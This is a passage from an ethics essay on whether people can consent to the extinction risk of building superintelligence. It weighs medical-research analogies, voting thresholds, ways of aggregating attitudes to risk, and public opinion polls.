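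Releasing genetically modified insects raises a similar problem on a larger scale, because the insects may reach people who never heard of the study. Some ethicists would require consent from everyone who might be affected. Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, replies that this would make research impossible, since one refusal would stop a study. Giving everyone a veto can also be contradictory. Suppose a man slightly endangers pedestrians if he drives, and his downstairs neighbour, whose ceiling might collapse, if he stays at home. If each of them could forbid the risk, he could neither drive nor stay at home.

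Steel thinks that communities should control such risks collectively, and that in a democracy they already do so through law. Researchers who follow the rules of a legitimate state therefore have the community's permission. But this permission protects people only as well as the rules do, and Steel notes that US research rules set no specific limit on the risk to bystanders.

### Compulsory vaccination

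Governments also impose medical risks on people who refuse them. During a smallpox outbreak in 1902, the health board of Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered residents to get vaccinated. Henning Jacobson refused because he thought the vaccine was useless and might infect him, and a court fined him $5. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the US Supreme Court upheld the state's power to require vaccination by seven votes to two. According to *The Legacy of Jacobson v Massachusetts* (2005), the principle is that individual freedom must sometimes give way to the common welfare.

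Supporters of a ban on superintelligence can cite *Jacobson* because it lets the state limit a person's control over his own body when his choice endangers others. People willing to accept the risk of superintelligence can also cite it. If a city may impose the small risk of a vaccine on Jacobson for everyone's good, perhaps a government may impose the risk of superintelligence on people who refuse it. But Cambridge's vaccine was an established remedy for a disease already spreading through the city. Jacobson could also stay unvaccinated by paying a $5 fine, whereas people who refuse the risk of superintelligence could not pay to be spared from extinction.

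### The rule these cases share

In all the cases where a patient or volunteer takes a risk that others might share, her consent is required but is not enough. The risk to bystanders must also be small, researchers must reduce it where they can, and a public body must approve it. *Jacobson* is different because the state overrode a refusal, but in that case too a public authority made the decision and the risk it imposed was small.

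Practice does not always follow this rule. *Regulating impact on bystanders in clinical trials* found that some research guidelines give bystanders little or no consideration, while others protect them more than participants. The rule is therefore a standard that the more careful authorities follow rather than a settled principle of medicine.

Under the rule for treatments that put bystanders at risk, one person's refusal cannot block a treatment. Regulators have allowed pig organ transplants despite a remote chance of a worldwide epidemic. They did not seek worldwide consent, although the US Public Health Service recognised that the danger crosses borders. Anyone who says that nobody may ever put humanity at risk without everyone's consent would therefore have to oppose these transplants too.

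Superintelligence poses a much larger risk than pig-organ transplants. No patient is known to have caught a PERV (a pig retrovirus), and an infected patient would still have to pass it on many times before it became a pandemic. Many AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, which is not near-zero. The FDA would be very unlikely to approve a transplant with a 10% chance of killing everyone, even if the patient consented.

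Containment is the other difficulty. If a pig virus infected a recipient, doctors could isolate her, trace her contacts and suspend other transplants. They could also try antiretroviral drugs, some of which work against PERVs in the laboratory. These measures might fail, but doctors would have time to try them. Scher and colleagues warn that a superintelligence might not leave time to respond. A transplant recipient can also reduce the risk to others by accepting blood tests for life and not donating blood, but no restriction on a heart patient who hopes for an AI cure would make the AI any safer for her neighbours.

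The medical cases support bans that can be lifted better than permanent ones. When the FDA imposed its hold in 1997, it listed what companies had to do to end it, and trials were starting again within months. Unlike a permanent ban such as the one in Sanders's bill, a ban that ends when developers can show that superintelligence is safe resembles that hold, though it might last far longer. Someone with a failing heart could reasonably ask any government that bans superintelligence what evidence would lift the ban.

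### Whether a larger benefit permits a larger risk

People willing to take the risk could object that this comparison ignores the size of the benefits. Pig organs might help many thousands of patients a year, while superintelligence might cure most diseases for everyone. If regulators accept a tiny risk for a modest benefit, perhaps they should accept a much larger risk for an enormous one.

Some bioethicists would agree with the principle. *Bystanders, risks, and consent* (2020) argues that how much risk is permissible depends on what a trial might achieve. On this account, participants usually have to consent because researchers would otherwise be using them for other people's benefit. Harm to a bystander is a side effect, which is easier to justify, so researchers may sometimes expose her to a significant risk of serious harm without asking her. People who refuse superintelligence would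 be bystanders in this sense, because building it doesn't require using them. This is probably the best support the willing can find in the medical research literature.

How much this argument can justify depends on how much longer people would live. Consider a hypothetical pig-organ programme that gives 10,000 patients 10 extra years each but has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a pandemic that kills 10 million people. If the victims would each have lived another 40 years, the programme gains 100,000 years of life and loses 400 on average, a ratio of 250 to 1. The table compares this programme with superintelligence, assuming that all 8 billion people have 40 years left and that every survivor gets the cures.

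| Gamble | Years gained for each year lost, on average |
|---|---|
| Pig-organ programme | 250 |
| Superintelligence, 10% extinction risk, 20 extra years | 4.5 |
| Superintelligence, 10% extinction risk, 1,360 extra years | About 300 |
| Superintelligence, one-in-a-million extinction risk, 20 extra years | 500,000 |

The objection is partly right. With a one-in-a-million risk, even a modest gain in lifespan makes superintelligence look far better than the transplants. With a 10% risk, superintelligence matches them only if survivors gain about 1,100 years, most of the 1,360 in Bostrom's calculation. No regulator has said that a ratio of 250 to 1 is necessary, and someone might think 4.5 to 1 is good enough.

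But regulators do not approve treatments on such ratios alone. They start with a few patients and expose more people to the risk as evidence of benefit accumulates, which would not be possible with superintelligence. The Zika panel also asked whether safer research could achieve a similar result. For superintelligence, the safer research would include narrow medical AI and a later, more careful attempt at superintelligence. The relevant benefit is therefore only what people would gain by building superintelligence now rather than pursuing these alternatives. That could still be a great deal, because many people alive today would die during the wait.

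## What consent requires and why it fails for a risk no one can escape

Regulators let patients receive pig organs without asking everyone who might catch a virus as a result. For a danger as large as superintelligence, asking everyone would be better. If every person alive gave valid consent, nobody could complain that others had risked their life.

Consent is valid when a competent, adequately informed person voluntarily agrees to something specific and is free to refuse or change her mind. Adults who want life-extending AI can meet most of these conditions for their own lives, but it is much harder to see how everyone else could.

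### Competence and free choice

About 30% of the people alive today are under 18. Young children cannot weigh a risk of death against a longer life, so in medicine a parent or another proxy decides for them and should choose what is best for the child. Parents could reasonably accept a large risk from superintelligence if their child has a fatal disease, but they have less reason to if their child is a healthy newborn. If the newborn has 80 years left and success would add 20, a 20% risk of death would leave her life expectancy unchanged. Bostrom's timing formula gives a lower maximum risk for launching immediately. If waiting cuts the risk by 10% a year, her maximum is about 10%, even with 1,400 years of life to gain. At almost any risk in Hinton's range of 10% to 20%, her parents should therefore ask for a delay.

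A woman with advanced dementia also needs a proxy. Her proxy might decide the other way, because she has few years left and superintelligence might restore her mind. Both proxies would be acting responsibly, but the newborn and the woman cannot both get what their proxies chose.

A competent patient with a failing heart can voluntarily accept the risk of superintelligence, even if her only alternative is death. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, some people say a poor patient cannot voluntarily join a risky trial when he has no other way to get a life-saving drug. But the same reasoning would apply to a rich patient who will die unless she takes a drug with horrible side effects, and her doctors do nothing wrong by giving it to her.

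Ethicists also worry about "undue inducement", an offer so attractive that it clouds people's judgement, such as cash for a kidney. Centuries of extra life might have this effect on some people. But a large benefit is also a good reason to accept a large risk, and someone who has worked through figures like Bostrom's is still weighing the two.

Voluntariness is a bigger problem for people who go along with the risk reluctantly. On one account, consent is not voluntary enough when the offer itself unfairly removes options. A robber who demands money at gunpoint takes away the victim's option of keeping both money and life, and a company about to launch superintelligence similarly takes away everyone's option of living without the risk. So a man who stops resisting because he thinks superintelligence is coming anyway, and might at least cure his arthritis, has not consented.

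### Unknown odds and open-ended terms

There are three legal standards for what doctors must tell a patient: what doctors customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would want to know, or what this particular patient would want to know. Under any of them, a doctor should mention a serious chance of death. But experts put the chance of death from superintelligence anywhere from near zero to near certainty. If one surgeon told a patient that an operation was harmless and another told her that it would almost certainly kill her, she would want to know why they disagreed before she consented.

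Even the outcome is hard to describe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed AI researchers and asked each participant one of three questions about extinction, all of which combined it with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Someone deciding whether to take the risk would want separate figures, because she might accept a chance of living under machines that nobody controls but refuse the same chance of dying, or the reverse.

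People can still consent despite all this, just as a patient can consent to try a drug that has only passed Phase 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that ignorance of side effects need not invalidate consent if it results only from how early the research is. But if a company hid worrying test results, that would no longer be the only cause of people's ignorance, and their consent would be worth much less.

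A person's confidence can also depend on what is at stake. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines that he has carefully checked a revolver and says he knows it is empty. If somebody then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he can reasonably say no, because he needs to be surer to bet his life than to put the gun away. Many people who say that AI will never kill anyone may be in the same position. Hansson adds that for non-experts, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk.

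People who have never heard of superintelligence cannot consent to it. Some philosophers think a patient's consent can be valid even if she did not understand the risks, as long as her doctor explained them properly and gave her a fair chance to understand them. A farmer who has never heard of superintelligence has had no such chance. Reaching everyone like him would be an enormous task, and whoever did it would still have to explain why the experts disagree.

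The terms would also need explaining. Bioethicists usually frown on general consent, in which a patient tells her doctor to do whatever he thinks best. One exception is that, since 2018, American rules have let people who give blood for one study authorise its use in any future study. But agreeing to unspecified uses of a blood sample is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to risk one's life.

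Someone who says "I accept the risk of superintelligence" has not said who may build it, when, or who will control it. She might accept a 10% risk from a system that many governments oversee but refuse the same risk from one that a single company controls. Häggström points out that even success would probably cause havoc in the labour market and change every part of society. A patient's willingness to risk death for a cure doesn't imply that she agrees to lose her profession. She could set conditions, such as a risk below 20% and cures for everyone, but no developer would have to respect them.

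### A refusal that protects nobody

The Oviedo Convention, a European treaty on medicine and human rights, lets patients withdraw their consent at any time. *Mandatory Vaccination during the Period of a Pandemic* explains that this right has limits, including for the protection of public health. There are practical limits too. A patient can consent to a heart transplant even though she cannot change her mind halfway through. So although nobody could change their mind once a superintelligence was out of control, that does not by itself rule out consent to launching it.

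A person's options before the launch matter more. A patient who changes her mind about an operation can leave the hospital, but no one can withdraw from the risk of superintelligence. A woman who accepts that risk today faces the same danger as if she had refused it, and she cannot withdraw if she regrets her decision next year.

The risk from superintelligence is indivisible, because no one can take it without imposing it on everyone else. A patient can avoid the risks of surgery by refusing it, and others can still have the operation, but a person who refuses superintelligence remains at risk unless the project is stopped for everyone. Better information would not solve this problem. Even if 99.9% of the world's people fully understood the gamble and agreed to it, the 8 million who refused would be in as much danger as everyone else once it was launched.

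Indivisibility also works against people who want the gamble. If the refusers get their way, those who would have accepted the risk lose their chance of a cure, so each side can fairly say that the other is deciding for it. But people can only waive their own claims by consenting. If the refusers have a claim against a 10% risk of death, as the tests for imposing risk mostly suggest, other people's consent does not remove that claim.

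### The taxi at the bridge

Häggström imagines riding in a taxi with his two closest relatives. A bridge ahead has begun to open for a ship, and the driver asks whether to try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström says no, as almost anyone would.

He wrote this in August 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was about to release GPT-5. Häggström sees three differences between the driver and Altman, and thinks each gives Altman more reason for restraint. The driver knows the odds, far more is at stake in Altman's case, and the driver at least asks his passengers, whereas Altman had asked few or none of the 8 billion people he might be endangering. Häggström is right about the odds and the asking. The higher stakes are a less clear reason for restraint, because the possible benefits are greater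 too, and a cure for a fatal disease is worth much more than five minutes.

Suppose instead that one passenger wants to jump and two do not. If the driver can pull over, the two who refuse can get out, and the driver and the remaining passenger can attempt the jump. The case is then like surgery, because each person's consent settles what happens to that person. If the doors are jammed, the driver has to overrule at least one passenger.

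Now suppose the passenger who wants to jump is having a heart attack and the hospital is on the other side of the canal. If they wait for the ship, he has a 50% chance of dying. If they jump and land safely, he will live. With four people in the car, waiting leads to 0.5 deaths on average and jumping leads to 0.04. Many people would think the driver is allowed to jump, or that the other two passengers ought to agree. If the chance of a crash were 10%, jumping would lead to 0.4 deaths on average, only slightly fewer than waiting, and most people would hesitate to risk the other passengers' lives against their will.

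The sick man's consent adds very little to the case for jumping. The driver has reason to hurry because the man needs a hospital, and would have just as much reason if the man were unconscious. An objection from him would matter much more. If he said he did not want anyone to risk their life for him, the driver would have little excuse for jumping.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about AI. As far as they know, nobody has asked sick and dying people whether they want to put their families and countrymen in severe danger for a possible cure, or asked the families whether they consent. This is a fair challenge to anyone who speaks for the sick, especially since the people who made decisions for hospital patients over 80 misjudged how much life those patients would give up for better health. But Yudkowsky and Soares do not know how the sick would answer. Some would refuse to endanger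 their grandchildren, and others might think their grandchildren had as much to gain as they did.

### Projects that affect everyone

Engineers and planners have faced a version of this problem for decades, since a dam or a power station also affects people who never agreed to it. Some ethicists proposed borrowing informed consent from medicine. In 2006 Hansson argued that this does not work for groups, because planners often cannot identify exactly whom a project will affect and cannot realistically give each of those people the veto that a patient has. His main objection is that informed consent asks people to accept or reject a finished proposal, when they should also have a say in the alternatives.

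Among people now living, it is easy to identify who superintelligence would affect, because it would affect all of them. Giving each of them a veto is as unrealistic as it would be for any dam. People with vetoes would block one another, creating what Hansson calls "a society of stalemates", like Steel's driver, who could neither drive nor stay at home.

Hansson's point about finished proposals is the most useful one here because it also applies to people who want the gamble. A heart patient who has to choose between superintelligence with a 20% risk of extinction and no superintelligence ever might accept the risk. She might answer differently if she could also choose ten more years of safety research and a large programme of narrow medical AI. If she isn't offered these options, we learn little from her yes about what she wants.

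The closest comparison is geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate to counter global warming. Some methods, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, would affect the whole world. Under the Oxford Principles, an influential set of guidelines, researchers should ideally obtain the prior informed consent of the people their work affects. In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong explains why this would be hard. Researchers could not reach everyone, expect everyone to agree, or ask people who are not yet born. Scientists do not know enough about the effects to inform anyone fully, and people who cannot opt out may not be choosing freely.

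Wong argues that people who insist on everyone's explicit consent to geoengineering are assuming a particular ideal of democracy, in which those affected by a decision take part in it directly. Someone who prefers representative democracy might think a legitimate government's decision is enough, so Wong does not conclude that geoengineering must be illegitimate. But he also distinguishes the legitimacy of a decision from the justification owed to each person it puts at risk. A properly elected government could approve superintelligence and still owe the people who refuse a reason for endangering them.

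Pacaol and Tumulak (2026), in *Earned Consent*, go further and argue that consent to solar geoengineering can be overridden. Public health offers some support for this view. *Would it be legally justified to impose vaccination in Israel?* cites the bioethicist James Childress and his colleagues, who think respect for autonomy does not always require consent in public health. Governments also change traffic rules without asking each citizen, even though the changes alter everyone's chance of dying on the road.

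These examples show that a government may sometimes act without everyone's consent, not that everyone has consented. The need for consent also varies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the case for full informed consent is strongest when an intervention is risky, would change people's lives, raises controversial questions of value, and is controlled by someone with conflicting interests and little supervision. Superintelligence built by competing companies would have all of these features, while a new speed limit has few of them.

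Häggström concludes that informed consent, as bioethicists understand it, does not suit projects that affect whole societies. Giving everyone a veto would stop large projects, but without one, some people bear the effects without having agreed. He does not think this frees AI companies to go ahead, and he asks for democratic consent from the population instead. Defenders of the gamble might prefer one of three substitutes that require no vote.

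### Consent through using AI products

People can consent without saying so. A patient who holds out her arm when a nurse approaches with a syringe has tacitly consented to the injection. Someone might argue that the customers of AI companies have tacitly consented to the risk from AI in much the same way. They use the products and often pay for them, which helps to finance the next systems, and many of them have heard the warnings. If they seriously objected to the risk, they could stop using the products.

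The patient's gesture counts as consent because she and the nurse both understand what it means. There is no shared understanding that subscribing to a chatbot means accepting a risk of extinction. If a woman used a chatbot to polish a letter to her senator demanding a ban on superintelligence, it would be absurd to say that she had thereby consented to superintelligence. Billions of people do not use chatbots at all.

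Some defenders of tacit consent point to organ donation, which many countries presume people agree to unless they say otherwise. That policy is easiest to defend when opting out is simple and effective. Someone who rejects the risk from AI can cancel all her subscriptions, but that doesn't change her chance of dying.

Wong considers a broader version, in which people who have accepted one risk implicitly accept others of a similar size. By this reasoning, anyone who travels by car has accepted any chance of extinction no greater than the danger of driving. This would cover at most a small risk from superintelligence. It also assumes that experts can measure both risks on one scale, and that people who accept a danger for one purpose would accept it for another. Wong worries that the experts would then be making decisions for everyone else. Someone who drives to work every day accepts the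 dangers of the road but may well find a much smaller chance of human extinction unacceptable.

### "They would agree if they understood"

Another substitute is hypothetical consent, the agreement people would give under stated conditions. Doctors rely on something like it when they treat an unconscious stranger, since almost anyone in that position would want to live. A defender of the gamble could say that many refusers have never seriously considered living for centuries, because they grew up expecting to die at about 80. The defender could then argue that they would agree if they understood how much they stood to gain, so developers may proceed as if they had agreed.

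This reasoning works best for people who cannot answer for themselves, such as infants. But healthy infants have the most years to lose, and Bostrom's own formula favours a delay for them at most of the risks Hinton considers plausible. Most people who refuse are competent adults, and in medicine a patient's refusal counts even when it rests on a mistake. If a patient turns down a safe operation because she has misunderstood the facts, and there is no time to correct her, present medical practice still does not allow her doctors to operate against her will.

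It is also doubtful that the refusers would agree. Working out what reasonable people would accept requires an assumption about how they deal with risk, and Hansson notes that philosophers have found no single rule that everyone would adopt. If Buchak is right, a cautious person and a bold one can both be reasonable. The woman with 60 years left would lose 20 of them, on average, in a 50% gamble, so her refusal does not rest on a misunderstanding.

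Wong also argues that since nobody has actually agreed, hypothetical consent must get its authority from something else, presumably the values that make the imagined agreement seem fair. One could then appeal to those values directly. If the reason for launching is that longer lives are worth the risk, a defender should argue for that, and the refusers can argue back. Saying that the refusers would have agreed only makes the dispute look settled.

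Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* makes a related criticism of Bostrom's paper, which mostly counts people's years and well-being rather than what they say they want. He suggests asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects that most would name no figure and would dismiss the question as absurd. This is a guess rather than a survey result, but it is probably right about many people.

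Häggström imagines a defender of early launch who answers that such people are confused about their own interests and that the launch would give them what they really want. He calls this paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good. He does not oppose all paternalism, but he rejects imposing a 95% chance that everyone dies for the sake of much longer lives. He does not attribute this answer to Bostrom, whom he criticises for not discussing consent at all.

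The charge of paternalism is especially damaging to the argument from consent, because people willing to take the risk reject paternalism when it is directed at them. If they may overrule someone's refusal on the grounds that she would agree if she understood, a government may overrule them on the grounds that they would refuse if they understood. A ban would then respect their autonomy as much as a launch would respect hers. Anyone who finds this defence of a ban ridiculous should also reject the same defence of a launch.

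### Consent inferred from benefit

The remaining substitute for actual consent is to infer it from the benefit. Most people want to live longer in good health, and people generally agree to things that are good for them. If superintelligence gives someone who refuses the risk an average of 12 more years of life, one might say that she has no reasonable objection, and that this is as good as consent.

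People can benefit from things they never agreed to. If a neighbour sells a woman's house for twice its value while she is on holiday and gives her all the money, she is richer and may even be pleased, but she did not consent to the sale. In the same way, someone who refused to consent to the launch of a superintelligence, and later accepts a cure it produced, has not agreed to the launch. She is making the best of a decision that other people made. If superintelligence kills everyone, there will be no benefit from which to infer her consent. Before the launch there is only an expected benefit, and she disputes that it is worth the risk.

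Hansson treats benefit more carefully. His test is whether a risk is part of an equitable system that works to the advantage of each person exposed. This test allows people to exchange different risks. For example, one person may live near a factory whose products she never uses, and buy goods from another factory that pollutes someone else's town. But a society could not give its lower class all the dangerous jobs merely because its members were slightly better off than they would be outside society.

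Hansson offers this test as a condition for overriding a person's right, not to determine whether she has agreed. A developer who shows that superintelligence would be good for the people who refuse it and would treat them fairly has a serious argument for going ahead without their consent, but he cannot claim that they consented.

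## Votes, vetoes and what the public says it would accept

If building superintelligence required everyone's consent, each person alive would have a veto. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so if only 1% refused, 82 million people would veto the project. By stopping the project, just one of them could deny a cure to every patient on Earth, including billions who were ready to take the risk.

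The strongest objection to requiring everyone's consent is that one person could block a superintelligence with a one-in-a-million extinction risk as easily as one with a 10% risk. That person would not need a good reason and might be holding out for money. Even Häggström, who wants far more restraint from AI companies, concedes that asking everyone would amount to a blanket prohibition, and that this may go too far.

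But the objection does not show that a few executives may decide for everyone. Many voting rules lie between those extremes, and some are much easier to defend.

### How large a majority

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock proposed a way of choosing between voting rules in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagined a person who has to pick a rule before she knows what proposals will come up. She expects some harm from decisions that other people make against her will. That harm shrinks as the required majority grows and disappears under unanimity, because she can then block anything that hurts her. But reaching agreement takes time and effort, which rise steeply near unanimity, when each remaining holdout can demand a lot in return for her vote. The best rule minimizes the total of the expected harm and the time and effort spent reaching agreement.

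Buchanan and Tullock saw nothing special about a 50% threshold. People might let one official choose the colour of their town's buses, because being overruled would do them little harm. Buchanan and Tullock expected people to want much larger majorities for decisions that could seriously harm them, such as taking away established property rights.

Few things could be worse than being overruled about a 10% risk of extinction, so their method seems to call for a very large majority. But the delay in reaching agreement is also unusually harmful here. According to a passage from Bostrom that Häggström quotes, about 170,000 people die every day, which comes to 62 million a year. If superintelligence could save some of them, each extra year spent persuading holdouts means deaths that could have been prevented.

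Nobody can measure these costs well enough to calculate an exact percentage, but the method implies that the required majority should rise with the risk. For someone with 40 years left, a one-in-a-million risk of death reduces life expectancy by about 20 minutes, and a simple majority might be enough to impose that on her. A 10% risk reduces it by four years, before counting any benefit.

Those who have proposed a standard of consent for superintelligence are mostly vague about numbers. Häggström says it is reasonable to ask for consent from a "solid majority of the world's population". In his earlier paper, he wanted elections in which AI risk was central to the campaign and voters understood it, and he noted that neither condition had been met.

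The nonprofit Future of Life Institute launched the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Fortune (2025) counted more than 1,000 signatories, including the Trump ally Steve Bannon. The full text, which appears in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is both "strong public buy-in" and a broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably. The Statement does not specify how much public support would be enough, or which public it means.

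Requiring both conditions prevents an enthusiastic public from voting through something that scientists thought deadly. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the Statement, described it as simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures, but under its terms a superintelligence that scientists agreed was safe would remain illegal until the public wanted it. A dying patient would then have a much stronger complaint against the ban, since using the system would no longer put the refusers' lives at serious risk. The refusers might still object for other reasons, such as losing their jobs, but these are weaker grounds for withholding a cure.

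The strictest standard comes from Extinction Bounties, a website that proposes legal deterrents against catastrophic risks. Far more than 99% of humanity would have to agree before anyone took irreversible steps. This standard is mainly a response to people who think AI should replace humanity, but the site also calls for democratic scrutiny of any proposal that would endanger the species.

| Share of humankind that must agree | Most people the rule could overrule |
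|---|---|
| Just over half | 4.1 billion |
| Two-thirds | 2.7 billion |
| 99% | 82 million |
| Everyone | None |

Even a 99% rule could overrule about as many people as live in Germany.

An agreement among companies would be at the opposite extreme. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their OpenAI statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, gives human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the AI laboratories would agree on the limits among themselves and would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

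By Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning, such a deal among laboratories is easy to reach because so few parties have to agree, but everyone else can be overruled. The limits might well make people safer, but neither the patients who want to gamble nor the people who refuse would have a vote on them.

### Whether a majority may risk a minority's lives

Majorities routinely impose some risks on minorities. A legislature can raise the speed limit over the objections of people who think it will kill them. But there are things no majority may do. Ten patients who need organs may not vote to take them from an eleventh person.

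Launching superintelligence is only partly like taking organs, because the people who vote for the launch face the same chance of death as everyone else. This gives them a strong reason to be careful, which the ten patients in the organ case don't have. It is the best argument for letting a majority decide, and it is stronger than any argument a company could give for deciding alone.

People who face the same chance of death do not all have the same amount to lose. Consider a group of ten, in which six people have 9 years left and four have 60. Launching superintelligence has a 50% chance of killing them all, and otherwise gives each of them 20 more years. On average, the six older people each gain 5.5 years and the four younger ones each lose 20. A simple vote ignores how much each voter has at stake, so if everyone votes for the longer expected life, the launch wins by six votes to four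 even though the group as a whole can expect to lose 47 years.

People who lose an election usually accept the result because they keep their basic rights and may win next time. Extinction would take away that second chance. People who die waiting for a cure lose it too, so this argument does not only support those who would refuse the risk. However, a legislature can repeal a ban that turns out to be a mistake.

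A majority vote is a fair way to settle a dispute when the losing side can reasonably be expected to accept the result. That expectation is plausible for a one-in-a-million risk. If the risk were 10%, a vote would make the decision more legitimate, but it would not remove the claims of the people who voted no.

People willing to take the risk also have a reason to be wary of majority rule. If a majority may impose the risk on people who refuse it, it may also ban the technology even for people who want it.

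### Who would vote

Since about 30% of people are children, a 60% majority of adults would be only 42% of all people. More than 71% of adults would have to vote for a launch for their votes to represent even half of all people. Parents could vote on behalf of their children, but a parent with a serious illness would have a conflict of interest.

A national vote would leave out far more people. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so even if every one of them agreed to the risk, about 96% of the people exposed to it would have had no say. Countries normally decide for themselves because the results fall mainly on their own citizens, but the results of superintelligence would fall on people everywhere. An American ban has the same problem, because it could take away a Kenyan patient's hope of a cure although she cannot vote in American elections. Her complaint is weaker than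 that of a Kenyan who refuses the risk and is put in danger anyway by an American launch, because the ban leaves other countries free to look for cures.

No one has held a worldwide referendum. An agreement among governments is more realistic, but many governments do not hold free elections, so their signatures would be weak evidence of what their people accept.

### Combining cautious and bold attitudes to risk

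A yes-or-no vote also doesn't record why people vote as they do. A more careful government might try to find the policy that best fits everyone's attitude to risk. If Buchak is right that both cautious and bold attitudes can be reasonable, this is hard to do. In 2020 the philosopher Simon Blessenohl argued that the attempt leads to a dilemma. As Cibinel's *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022) sums it up, sometimes we must choose either something that everyone likes less or something that is sure to turn out worse.

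An example with two patients shows how this can happen. A new drug has an even chance of adding 10 years to a patient's life or adding nothing. There is only one dose, and the other patient gets an older treatment with a certain result. The cautious patient would rather have 4 extra years for certain than take the new drug, while the bold patient would rather take the new drug than have 6 extra years for certain.

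Under plan A, the cautious patient gets 4 certain years and the bold one gets the new drug. Under plan B, the cautious patient gets the new drug and the bold one gets 6 certain years. Both prefer plan A.

| | Years added if the drug works | Years added if the drug fails |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Cautious 4, bold 10 | Cautious 4, bold 0 |
| Plan B | Cautious 10, bold 6 | Cautious 0, bold 6 |

Whether or not the drug works, one patient gets 6 years under plan B and one gets 4 under plan A. The remaining patient under plan B gets as many years as the remaining patient under plan A. If it does not matter which patient gets which years, plan B is certain to do more good, but a doctor who respects what both patients want must choose plan A.

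A government could not divide up the risk from superintelligence as the doctor divides the treatments, but Blessenohl's problem is still a reason not to assume that everyone's attitudes have a fair average. Hayashi (2020), in *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?*, reaches a similarly discouraging result from two modest requirements. A society should become more cautious when its members do, and it should prefer one gamble to another if everyone in it does. Hayashi proves that, as long as people's rankings of guaranteed outcomes stay the same, a society that meets both requirements must always copy a single individual's attitude to risk.

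*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) separates three philosophical views about choosing for someone else: we may use any reasonable attitude to risk, we must use a particular one, such as a cautious one, or we should defer to the other person's own. Buchak favours deferring. The philosopher Luc Bovens thinks it reasonable to be more careful with other people's lives than they would be themselves.

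No policy can defer to everyone when people disagree about a risk they all share. The article describes a proposal by Tobey Scharding that a public risk is justifiable if a person with the population's average attitude to risk would accept it. Suppose half of a population would accept at most an 18% risk of death for 20 extra years and the other half would accept up to 56%, as the cautious and bold people with 40 years left do in Buchak's model. Averaging the weights they give to survival produces a limit of about 30%. That compromise is workable for a flood barrier, but for extinction it would expose the cautious half to a far higher risk of death than they accept.

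Appealing to caution may not settle the matter either. Mogensen's *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* discusses an argument that caution on behalf of future people makes preventing extinction less important, because their lives might go very badly if humanity survives. Mogensen objects to this argument, but it shows that the cautious choice is not obvious when people disagree about which outcome is worst.

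Cibinel's own solution to the dilemma is to look at the complaints each person could make about a decision. This suits superintelligence better than averaging does, because it counts the refuser's objection separately instead of merging it into a total.

Even a unanimous vote to launch superintelligence would need careful interpretation. Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, defends respect for unanimous preferences only where people share the same evidence and agree on the probabilities. Voters on superintelligence would not meet those conditions. One might vote yes because she thinks the danger is imaginary, and another because he is dying and would accept even odds. They would agree on the launch but not that the risk was worth taking, since she doesn't believe there is much risk.

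### What polls show about extinction and superintelligence

The most detailed American evidence is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its Statement. The firm surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It first described "superhuman AI" to them as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks, which is nearly the same as superintelligence. It also told them that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks.

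According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% of those questioned said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The 64% includes the 30% who chose "never", so fewer than a third supported the kind of permanent ban that Sanders's bill proposes.

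The Institute campaigns for a ban, and its leaders have stretched these findings. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence, apparently counting everyone except the 5% who wanted development as quickly as possible. But Bryson Gillette classed 16% of adults as "bought in" to developing superhuman AI under current conditions and another 16% as ambiguous, and Tegmark's 95% includes many of these people. His colleague Anthony Aguirre said that the Institute had asked humanity whether this was OK and AI companies had not, but the Institute had asked only 2,000 Americans.

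The poll also gives some idea of how better information might change a vote. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what current AI can do. Among the highest scorers, 79% thought possible extinction was a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the lowest scorers. But knowledge does not make everyone cautious, since 52% of respondents who worked in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development.

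The split by age is more surprising. In this poll, 45% of those opposed to developing superintelligence under current conditions were 55 or over, while supporters were disproportionately young and male. If people had answered according to the years they had to gain or lose, the old would have been the most supportive. Older people may doubt that the cures would arrive in time for them, or they may be thinking of their grandchildren. Whatever the reason, nobody should assume that the old and the sick want the gamble just because it would suit them according to a model.

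Other polls have asked about extinction more briefly, and the answers depend heavily on the question. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) asked by text message whether AI presents a risk of extinction in the next twenty years. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports how many American voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction.

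| Poll | Sample | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 1,128 US adult citizens | 14–16 August 2025 | 16% put AI among the likeliest causes of extinction; 55% chose nuclear war |
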